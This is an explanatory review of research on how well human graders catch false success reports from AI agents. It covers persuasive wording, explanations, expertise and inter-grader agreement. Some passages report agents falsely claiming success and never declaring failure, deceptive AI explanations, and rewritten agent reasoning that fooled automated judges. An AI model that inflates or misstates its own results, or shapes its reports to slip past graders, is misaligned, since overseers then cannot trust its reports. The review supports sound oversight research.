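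The high share of wrong answers in the controlled study also matters. With the old interface, a third of the answers graders accepted were wrong (11 of 33). If the same graders checked the capable desktop agent tested by Kumar and colleagues, 19% of whose success claims were false, only about one in ten accepted claims would be false. But when fewer claims are false, graders are also justified in accepting them more readily. At 19%, a grader with a d-prime of 1.5 who considers both kinds of error equally bad should accept about 59% of wrong answers rather than 46%, and about one in eight accepted claims would be false.

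There is also some doubt about which answers were wrong. The researchers chose questions from a benchmark that has one official answer for each, but real requests are often less definite. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Magentic-UI also treated the family as Washington State residents for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but as nonresidents for the aquarium, where a visitor has to tick a box to claim residency. Zhang and colleagues used the children's museum question too, but their version specifies that the family lives in Washington.

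If a grader rejects the official answer because they made a different but reasonable assumption, that counts as a false rejection. This can't have affected the controlled study much, since people rejected only two right answers. The opposite case, where a grader accepts an officially wrong answer because it is good enough for them, could matter more. If this was true of three of the eleven people who accepted a wrong answer with the old interface, and the study had counted those three answers as right, the false acceptance rate would fall from 46% to 38%.

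Finally, these experiments cover only checking after the agent has finished. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits for an agent in advance, planned with it and watched it work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues removed those opportunities from their last two studies to measure error-finding on its own. A user who helped write the plan may know where the agent is likely to go wrong, but may also find the finished run more reasonable because it follows that plan. Neither experiment can show which effect is stronger.

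## What happens when the report is made more convincing

Many people in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers because the agent's procedure looked reasonable. To measure the effect of such impressions, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only its presentation. Wen and colleagues' training changed the content and style of the arguments together, so their results can't isolate the effect of either. Other experiments change one feature at a time, but they are all indirect evidence because participants judged answers, headlines or a robot's chances of success, not an agent's report of its own work.

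### How a persuasive feature can change the grades

A confident tone can help or mislead a grader, depending on which reports have it. Suppose half of all reports are false, and a grader's own impression separates true reports from false ones with a d-prime of 1.5. The grader also believes that true reports sound more confident, by one standard deviation on average, and gives tone the weight it would deserve if that were true. The table assumes that tone varies independently of the grader's own impression and that accepting a false report is as harmful as rejecting a true one.

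| Tone of the reports | *d′* | True reports accepted | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader ignores tone | 1.5 | 77% | 23% |
| True reports sound more confident, as the grader believes | 1.8 | 82% | 18% |
| Every report sounds as confident as a typical true one | 1.5 | 86% | 34% |
| Confidence has no connection with truth | 1.2 | 73% | 27% |
| False reports sound more confident | 0.7 | 64% | 36% |

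If every report sounds confident, the grader accepts more true reports and more false ones, but is no worse at telling them apart. Adding a persuasive feature equally to right and wrong answers should therefore mainly lower the grader's threshold for accepting an answer.

### Length and confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. The study measured confidence rather than acceptance, so it doesn't provide a false acceptance rate. The effect of a longer report may also depend on the grader, since longer accounts made some of the language models tested by Chen and colleagues stricter.

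*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an assertive style distorted how many factual errors people perceived in a model's output. The models are now outdated, but the finding was an early reason not to treat human ratings as a measure of truth.

Less confident wording can have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with the help of AI answers, some of which began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. However, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that people with access to the AI, even though they could also search the web, still did worse overall than people without it. If people had been accepting the AI's answers too readily, a hedge on every answer could have improved their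 accuracy just by making them stricter, so the gain from hedging doesn't show that they became better at recognising wrong answers.

### A warmer tone

Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth on 199 people, who each answered six factual multiple-choice questions. Each question came with an answer from the chatbot, and three of these answers were right and three were wrong. Some participants had a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, then added an enthusiastic opening, emojis and a friendly closing to each. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source.

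When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth had no significant effect on people's accuracy (*p* = 0.35), but people were significantly more likely to choose the warm chatbot's wrong answer (*p* = 0.03). Both results are possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Analysing accuracy alone would have missed this rise in false acceptance.

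The paper gives its estimates as log odds, which the next table converts into percentages. They apply to an average participant and an average question, when the first chatbot answer the participant saw was wrong.

| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 35% | 53% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 75% | 85% |
| *d′* | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| *c* | −0.2 | −0.6 |

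Warmth seems to have lowered the threshold and left discrimination almost unchanged, as one would expect when right and wrong answers are both warm. The evidence isn't strong, though. The increases for right answers (*p* = 0.057) and for all answers (*p* = 0.077) narrowly missed significance. The estimates also adjust for people's trust in chatbots and for how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so warmth may have influenced the ratings, and adjusting for them could then hide or exaggerate its effect. The difference in tone was also modest, with people rating the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.7 on a seven-point scale and the neutral one's at 4.8.

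In Lijo's model, a persuasive report does harm because the grader checks less. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people consulted other sources, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Checking seems to have been a matter of habit, since 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened them for none. People were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.92), so they didn't find the errors by following their suspicions.

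Opening more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, but consulting other AI tools was. The choice of questions may explain this. The researchers looked for questions with confusing or conflicting sources, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, one wrong answer was that BlackRock had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025, when no firm had. Someone checking a wrong answer on the web could therefore easily find the same mistake. A grader who checks an agent's report against the pages the agent relied on faces a similar risk.

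### Explanations instead of the source

Explanations had a larger effect on false acceptance than warmth did. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. One group could read the full article. A second group saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and a third saw only an explanation by a language model.

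The researchers report overall accuracy and the share of answers people accepted. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these two figures are enough to calculate how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected correct ones.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
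| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| *d′* | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| *c* | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |
| Time per correct verdict | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Confidence in the verdict (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but the differences in how often people caught wrong answers were (*p* < 0.001). People with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article, but they also accepted nearly all the right answers, which largely offset those errors in their overall accuracy. About 21% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 11% for people with the full article and 9% for people with the paragraphs. This problem was not visible in the confidence ratings.

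Choosing a different share of wrong answers could have reversed the result. If people had judged correct answers and wrong answers each as accurately as before, but half the answers had been wrong, their overall accuracy would have been 82% with the article and 69% with explanations. With only 5% wrong, it would have been 90% with the article and 95% with explanations, so a developer who tested an accurate AI this way would conclude that explanations help.

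Most of the change was in the threshold. With 30% of answers wrong, the best threshold for the explanation group would be about −0.46 if both errors were equally harmful. Their actual threshold was −1.15, which would make sense only if rejecting a right answer were about three and a half times as harmful as accepting a wrong one. People with the paragraphs were too strict by the same standard. Irons and colleagues suggest people may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it.

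The explanations may have impaired people's judgment even though the values of d-prime are similar. The researchers had asked the language model to justify each answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. People may have rejected many wrong answers only because they had read why those answers were wrong. If a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers exposed the error and people rejected all of those answers, they would have accepted 79% of the other wrong ones. The value of d-prime for people who saw the explanations also depends heavily on how many of the answers they judged were wrong. It would be 1.7 if 29% were wrong and 2.0 if 31% were.

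People who read an explanation did not have the article, so the experiment can't separate the persuasive effect of the explanation from the loss of evidence. The instructions may have added to the effect. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but that AI was prompted only to give a justification. People with explanations trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than people with the article did (5.4 compared with 4.1 out of 7), but they trusted the explanations no more than the other group trusted the article.

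Explanations reduced accuracy the most for lists and summaries. For short facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy hardly differed between the groups. One of the summaries described an experiment in which researchers put out carrion so that predators would leave birds' nests alone. According to the article, this cut the share of nests lost to predators from 53% to 22%. The wrong version instead mentioned a 35% rise in breeding success, which sounds just as plausible. Work reports contain many statements of this kind, so the result for summaries is probably more relevant, although it comes from an exploratory analysis.

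Less careful people may also make more errors than these rates suggest, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles that participants finished in under 30 seconds or for which they hardly opened the supporting material. But the participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and professionals who maintain such data may be less willing to accept an explanation.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (Danry et al., 2024) tested the effect of an AI's explanation separately from the effect of its verdict. About 1,200 people judged news headlines after an AI had classified them as true or false. When the AI was wrong, adding a deceptive explanation made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less than the wrong classification alone did. The explanations therefore made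 people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Explanations whose logic didn't support the classification were less persuasive, so people did examine the reasoning to some extent.

Citations might also persuade people who never open them. The chatbot in the warmth experiment was instructed always to link to its sources, but its links made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. The experiment had no version without links, so we can't tell whether the links made anyone more likely to accept an answer. We can't tell from the Magentic-UI test of a citation display either, because it used different tasks for each display.

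### Machines that estimate their own chances

A statement of confidence can improve decisions if it varies with the machine's real chance of success. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment in which 255 online participants supervised a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination without being caught by a motorcycle gang. Participants saw a map and decided whether to authorise or cancel the delivery. They earned money for a successful delivery, lost a little for cancelling, and lost a lot if they authorised a delivery that ended in capture.

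Some participants also saw the vehicle's estimate of how well the delivery would go, its estimate of how good its planning method was, or both. A control group saw neither. People who saw both estimates completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the vehicle. The summary doesn't give the number of doomed deliveries each group authorised or safe ones it cancelled, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better distinguishing safe deliveries from doomed ones and how much from a change in overall willingness to authorise.

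*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) added a comparison with random assessments. Its 155 online participants guided a robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could steer it themselves, let it drive or abort the mission. Each participant completed some missions without any statement from the robot and others in which it first announced its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". This statement was based on 100 simulated attempts at the same map for one group and chosen at random for the other.

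The robot fell into a crater less often when people saw the statements from simulations than when they saw none (*p* < 0.0001). The *p*-value is probably too small, because the test treated the 904 missions as independent, although each person completed several. People also aborted more missions when they had a statement, so some of the improvement may have come from greater caution rather than a better sense of which missions would fail.

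The researchers left the random statements out of this test, so it doesn't show that the statements had to be accurate to reduce failures. But people tended to follow the statements whether or not they were accurate, steering more themselves when the robot announced low confidence and letting it drive more when it announced high confidence. In the invented example of the confident tone, giving weight to a signal unrelated to the truth lowers d-prime from 1.5 to 1.2. A robot that states its confidence at random could make its supervisor's decisions worse in the same way.

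The robots also made these statements before the task, as predictions of success, and a separate calculation produced them. An agent usually writes its report after the task, with nothing to tie its tone to the chance that it is right. Kumar and colleagues' capable desktop agent never declared a failure, so its claims of success couldn't help anyone tell its good runs from its bad ones.

Israelsen and colleagues warn that a machine assesses itself using its own model of the task, which may be wrong. They suggest testing such assessments with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. If 81% of an agent's success claims are correct and it always states a 95% chance of success, it scores 0.174. If it always states 81%, it scores 0.154. The grader can then set a more suitable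 threshold, but the stated confidence doesn't help find the false claims unless it differs between true and false ones.

### When an opponent answers

Persuasiveness can also make judges more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a text the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Judges became better at identifying the right answer when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

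One reason is that a judge who compares two arguments doesn't need an acceptance threshold. If a polished style makes both arguments equally more convincing, the effect cancels out, whereas a grader who sees one report at a time would accept more false ones. Comparing is also easier. When half the reports are true, a grader with a d-prime of 1.5 can judge at most 77% of single reports correctly. Given one true and one false report, the same grader could pick the true one 86% of the time, assuming the two impressions vary independently.

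A debater also has a reason to point out the other side's mistakes. In Lijo's terms, an opponent who knows where the error is can greatly reduce the time the judge needs to find it. The debaters in this experiment could quote the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so a debater who invented a quotation risked being caught. If true answers are easier to defend under these conditions, making both debaters more persuasive helps the debater with the true answer more.

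A person who grades an agent's report normally hears only from that agent, and there may be no competing report that is true. A developer could have a second agent argue against every report, but that agent would need access to the files and the trace to find real errors, and it would also object to true reports. A simpler option is to ask one model to argue both for and against its own answer. According to Irons and colleagues, earlier studies suggest that this may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it.

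### Rewriting an agent's reasoning

The experiment closest to a test of persuasive work reports used automated graders. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote the reasoning that agents had stated during their runs, without changing the agents' actions, and had AI models judge whether the runs had succeeded. The largest increase in the false positive rate was 90%. This fits Advani's finding that confident closing language misled AI judges, but it doesn't establish that people would make the same mistakes. A person might skim the reasoning and look at the final screenshot, or might rely on the reasoning even more than a model does.

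No one appears to have published a human version of this design. Researchers could give two groups the same runs and change only the wording of the agent's report. Both groups would need to see both true and false reports, with access to the trace and the finished work, so that the researchers could tell whether persuasive wording changes what people check or only what they conclude. If the false acceptance rate started at 46%, as in the Magentic-UI study, detecting a rise to 60% would take about 200 independent verdicts on false reports in each group, compared with 24 in that study.

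## Expert and novice graders

Whether an expert accepts fewer false reports than a novice may depend on the kind of expertise. Suppose an agent reports that it has moved a hospital's billing records to a new database. One grader may understand databases (subject knowledge). Another may have reviewed hundreds of such changes and learned where to look for mistakes (reviewing experience). A third may have worked with this hospital's records and know that some patients have two account numbers (task knowledge). People often have one of these kinds of expertise without the others.

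No published experiment appears to compare experts with novices at grading an agent's report of its own work against a known truth. Dissanayake and colleagues included programming experience in their analysis of silent defects, but their participants repaired code instead of grading a report, and 71 defects are too few to divide between levels of experience. Many related studies cover only one group, so they cannot be used to measure what experience adds. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers planted small faults in AI-written code for students, while the 29 reviewers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) were all professionals. The evidence on expertise is indirect, because it comes from people judging code, medical images, ratings and research papers.

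### Programmers judging code

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each programmer saw ten short functions with assertions written by a language model, half of which were wrong, and judged whether each assertion was correct.

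The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, so their false acceptance rate was 51%. Their d-prime was only about 0.6. They were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. One incorrect assertion, for a function that returns the items two lists share, failed whenever an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed it was wrong.

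Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. The study may have missed an effect of experience, because most participants had between one and ten years of it and few were complete beginners or veterans. The study also had only about 360 verdicts on incorrect assertions. If we split those evenly between more and less experienced programmers, the difference in accuracy between the groups would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

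Accuracy is also a poor measure for this purpose. With the same d-prime, these programmers could have lowered their false acceptance rate from 51% to 38% by being stricter, but their accuracy would have risen only from 61% to 62%. If experienced programmers had been that much stricter than the others, an analysis of accuracy would barely have shown it.

In a follow-up, ten other programmers, nine of them with more than five years of experience, thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. The researchers had deliberately included functions that the first group had found hard, so intuition may be more accurate on ordinary code. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who were all experienced in Python, also accepted 30% of wrong programs even before the disputed training.

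A reviewer who misses an error may still have the knowledge to recognise it. In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code with planted security flaws, and 37% found one flaw while 53% found another. One of the flaws was the use of MD5, a method of scrambling passwords long known to be breakable. Among reviewers who hadn't been told to look for security problems, 79% missed it. These reviewers most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience (ten mentions), but some said they had been concentrating on other things (five) or had made wrong assumptions about the code (four).

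Developers who were told to focus on security were "eight times more likely" to find a flaw. This must refer to odds, since eight times a detection rate of 21% is more than 100%. An eightfold increase in odds would raise that rate to about 68%. The instruction gave the developers no new knowledge, so many who missed a flaw without it could probably have found it if they had been looking.

Experts' attention also depends on what they read first. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew their attention to particular places in the code. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they didn't save any time. An agent's report could similarly draw an expert's attention to the parts of the work it describes.

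### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The clearest comparison of experience levels comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

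| Radiologists | Images rated correctly, right suggestion | Images rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Wrong suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | at most 80% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | at most 75% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | at most 55% |

The last column gives only upper limits, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

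The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half of the images wrong. A hospital with a reliable AI system could easily overlook this difference between the groups. If only 5% of suggestions had been wrong, and radiologists had responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did here, the overall accuracy of the most and least experienced groups would have differed by about four percentage points.

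The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from resisting the AI and how much from being better at reading mammograms. The researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, and the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder. But inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the other groups to follow suggestions that were too high, so part of the difference probably came from deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions were meant to build its credibility, so the rates may not hold in everyday practice.

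*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, included the missing comparison. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, including scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Without AI, readers at all three experience levels rated about the same share of these scans unremarkable (60–63%). With the false marks, the share fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Since the groups' ratings were so similar without AI, the differences with it reflect how the readers responded to the AI. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings, apparently by three people.

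Grading a report could be easier than responding to a suggestion, because a grader only has to accept or reject the agent's claim, while a radiologist has to choose a category. It could also be harder, because a radiologist has the whole image in view, but the evidence about an agent's work may be spread over hundreds of files. A report also includes claims about what the agent did, such as having run a test, and a grader can't always check these by looking at the result.

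Some false reports indicate that there is nothing to find, as an AI does when it fails to mark a tumour. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists in another experiment detected a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. They also spent less time looking at those images. A statement such as "no other files needed changes" could similarly discourage an expert grader from checking the other files.

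### Teachers checking an AI's ratings

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well people with professional experience notice errors in an AI's judgments. The researchers recruited 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. After rating each video on their own, the raters saw an AI's ratings and its reasons, and said how much they agreed with each rating. They could then revise their own ratings. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's ratings by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were usable. They had warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them about the planted errors.

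The researchers counted an error as caught if the rater scored their agreement with the altered rating as 1 or 2 out of 5. Raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the altered rating was two points off, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. The 56% of errors they missed include those where the rater neither agreed nor disagreed, so the false acceptance rate was at most 56%.

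Dong and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.77, the same measure as Advani's AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Here it is the probability that a rater agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen correct rating, counting ties as half. Unlike the 44%, the AUC doesn't depend on how much disagreement counts as an objection. Under the usual assumptions, it corresponds to a d-prime of about 1. The 44% and 10% rates imply a similar d-prime, 1.1, and a strong tendency to accept ratings. With a d-prime of 1.1, raters who objected more readily could have caught about 71% of the errors, but would also have objected to about 29% of the correct ratings.

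Raters seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong. They revised 21% of their 312 ratings on the altered items and 17% of their 960 ratings on the correct ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their scores. But a rater whose rating is already sound should keep it when the AI gives a bad one. Only about 17% of the revisions on altered items, or roughly 11 of the 312 ratings, moved towards the planted error. Rating the videos before seeing the AI's opinion may have protected the raters from its errors, and people who grade agents' reports rarely judge the work before reading the report.

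A grader who doubts a report and has no earlier verdict to fall back on has to reject it. Evidence from trainee radiologists suggests that people don't always act on such doubts. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when residents classified an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. Similarly, a grader could notice that an agent skipped a test but approve the work anyway.

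Teaching experience also didn't make up for gaps in subject knowledge. The videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied in prophase I, but the copying happens before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI noticed the mistake. Dong and colleagues hadn't planted this error. They had removed planted errors that needed outside knowledge to check, so the raters missed more than half of a set of errors they could have caught from the video alone.

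EduPanel had no group without teaching experience, so it can't show whether that experience helped. Experience reviewing agents' work may not prevent mistakes either. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers re-examined 30 agent runs that human annotators had labelled successful, and judged that 8 had failed. They call this 27% a false positive rate, but it's the share of accepted runs that failed, not the share of failed runs that were accepted. Some of the disagreements may reflect different rules about what counts as success.

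### Graders who have already answered the question

Someone who has already done a task has an unusual advantage in grading another attempt at it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that hadn't yet been published, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to write its own paper. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

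Both authors rejected the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave a 2 to the paper on the personas that language models adopt and a 1 to the paper on detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. Their confidence was 4 and 5 out of 5.

These graders knew the field and its standards, as any expert would, but they had also spent months on the exact question. They knew which obvious ideas had failed when they tried them and how much work a convincing answer took. They could see that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones, and judge whether the agents had given them up too soon. A conference reviewer with only a few hours would have to rely much more on the agent's account of which approaches had failed.

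It isn't clear how much this extra knowledge changed the verdicts. In the data-detection paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The author who graded it called this "a huge leap". The agent's AI reviewer had made much the same objection without having done the research. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews included many of the experts' criticisms but mixed them in with numerous minor ones, while the experts recognised which problems were fatal. No independent expert in the field graded the same papers, so we can't tell whether one would have done as well as the authors.

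The two rejections don't establish an error rate, because there was no objective truth to compare them with and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. If both papers deserved rejection, a grader who wrongly accepts half of all bad papers would reject both one time in four, and a grader who rejects every AI-written paper would always reject both. The study also included no good AI-written paper, so it offers no evidence about false rejections. These could be more common among graders who know the task, because someone who has already solved a problem may undervalue a different approach.

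The experiment didn't test how well people catch false reports either. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. The authors judged whether the research was good enough, a question that a truthful report may not answer.

Few organisations could routinely use graders who have spent months on a question, because an agent saves little work if its supervisor has to do that before grading its answer. Graders with partial knowledge of the task are more realistic. For example, the maintainers who reviewed code for METR knew their projects' rules and history but hadn't solved every problem themselves.

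### Whether experts are safer

Experts may know more than novices but also spend less time checking. Lijo's model can show when this matters. In an invented example, 30% of reports are false, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and missing one wastes 600 minutes. An expert in the field takes 2.5 minutes on average to find an error, while a novice or an expert from another field takes 10. The novice and the expert in the field check for the optimal time under the model, but the expert from another field checks only for as long as would be enough in their own field.

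| Grader | Minutes of checking | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 28.7 | 5.6% |
| Expert in the field | 10.7 | 1.4% |
| Expert from another field | 10.7 | 34% |

An expert working in their own field checks for much less time than a novice and still accepts only a quarter as many false reports, so a short check isn't necessarily careless. But an expert who takes the same habits into an unfamiliar subject accepts six times as many as the novice. The novice does better there only because they know they are slow and check for longer. A novice who stopped after 10.7 minutes, as the expert does, would also accept 34% of false reports.

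Self-reports suggest that professionals check AI-written code more than beginners do. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who write software by describing what they want to an AI tool, divided equally among professional developers, novices and people with no training. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, which implies that more than half sometimes use code without checking it. Only the untrained group included people who said they never check. These answers don't measure how many errors anyone finds.

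Professionals also seem to spend longer checking work when they believe a machine did it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners, with an average of seven years' experience, as they reviewed code written by people. When a label falsely attributed a passage to AI, they looked at it for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not record how many the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The label did not change how far the practitioners' eyes jumped between resting points, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness.

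Experience with a particular agent may reduce checking. One of twelve regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described examining an AI's work at first, then leaving it to work on its own once it seemed to be doing well. This is reasonable if the agent is reliable, but the grader judges its reliability without counting the errors they missed. If 30% of an agent's reports are false and a grader catches half of them, the grader will have found only 15% of the reports to be false, and may decide that the agent needs less checking.

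## Whether graders agree, and what agreement shows

Graders can't count the errors they missed, so an organisation may ask a second person to grade the same reports and treat a shared verdict as more reliable. Agreement is easy to measure because it requires no independent check of what the agent did. Without that check, agreement can be high even when both graders are wrong.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

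The simplest measure of agreement is the share of reports on which two graders give the same verdict. That share can be high even if neither grader reads the reports, because two graders who each accept 95% of reports at random will agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

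In *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), human reviewers and an automated judge separately decided whether an agent had completed each of 100 computer tasks.

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People say success** | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| **People say failure** | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| **Total** | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The judge and the human graders agreed on 94 of the 100 tasks. By chance, they would have agreed on 0.29 × 0.23 + 0.71 × 0.77 = 61% of them, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.84 when calculated from the unrounded chance agreement. In all six disagreements, the judge rejected work that the human graders considered successful. A table with six accepted failures and no rejected successes would also give a kappa of 0.84, so kappa can't be used to infer the false acceptance rate.

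Kappa also depends on how often the graders accept reports. If two graders agree on 90% of reports, kappa is 0.80 when each accepts half of them and 0.44 when each accepts 90%. In the same study, kappa was undefined for tasks in the Chrome browser. People and the judge agreed that every sampled task had failed, so expected agreement was 100% and the formula divided by zero.

Researchers can therefore raise kappa through their choice of sample. For *Hippo* (2026), two people labelled 200 web-agent runs that a benchmark had accepted as either genuine or fortuitous successes. They agreed on 195, with a kappa of 0.95. Half of the sample came from runs that an automated judge had flagged as fortuitous, which kept chance agreement near 50%. If each person had labelled only 5% of the runs fortuitous, the same 97.5% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.74.

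### Two graders misled by the same report

In an invented example, two graders review the same 100 reports, half of them false. Many of the false reports cite a passing test that the agent ran on an old version of the file. Both graders see the test results and accept these reports. The table shows all their verdicts, with the number of false reports in brackets.

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects |
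|---|---|---|
| **Grader A accepts** | 70 (28 false) | 5 (2 false) |
| **Grader A rejects** | 5 (2 false) | 20 (18 false) |

The graders agree on 90% of the reports, with a kappa of 0.73. Yet each of them accepts 30 of the 50 false reports, a false acceptance rate of 60%, and grades only 65% of all the reports correctly. Requiring both to approve a report doesn't make an accepted report more likely to be true. Each grader accepts 75 reports, of which 40% are false, and 40% of the 70 that both accept are also false.

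Suppose two other graders have the same error rates but make their mistakes independently. They agree on only 67% of reports, and kappa is 0.12. This second pair is more useful, because only 31% of the reports they both accept are false, but a manager who looked only at agreement would prefer the first pair.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When two graders give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. For the first pair, that minimum is 5%, and the real error rate is 35%. Agreement doesn't set a useful maximum on the error rate, because two graders who always agree could both be wrong every time.

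### Programmers who agreed with each other more than with the truth

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that shared errors are a problem. The programmers' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth, defined as whether the program passed all the benchmark's tests. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

If the programmers had made their errors independently, the correlation between two programmers' judgments would have been about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The observed 0.63 is much higher, so two programmers judging the same program must have responded to something in common besides whether it was correct.

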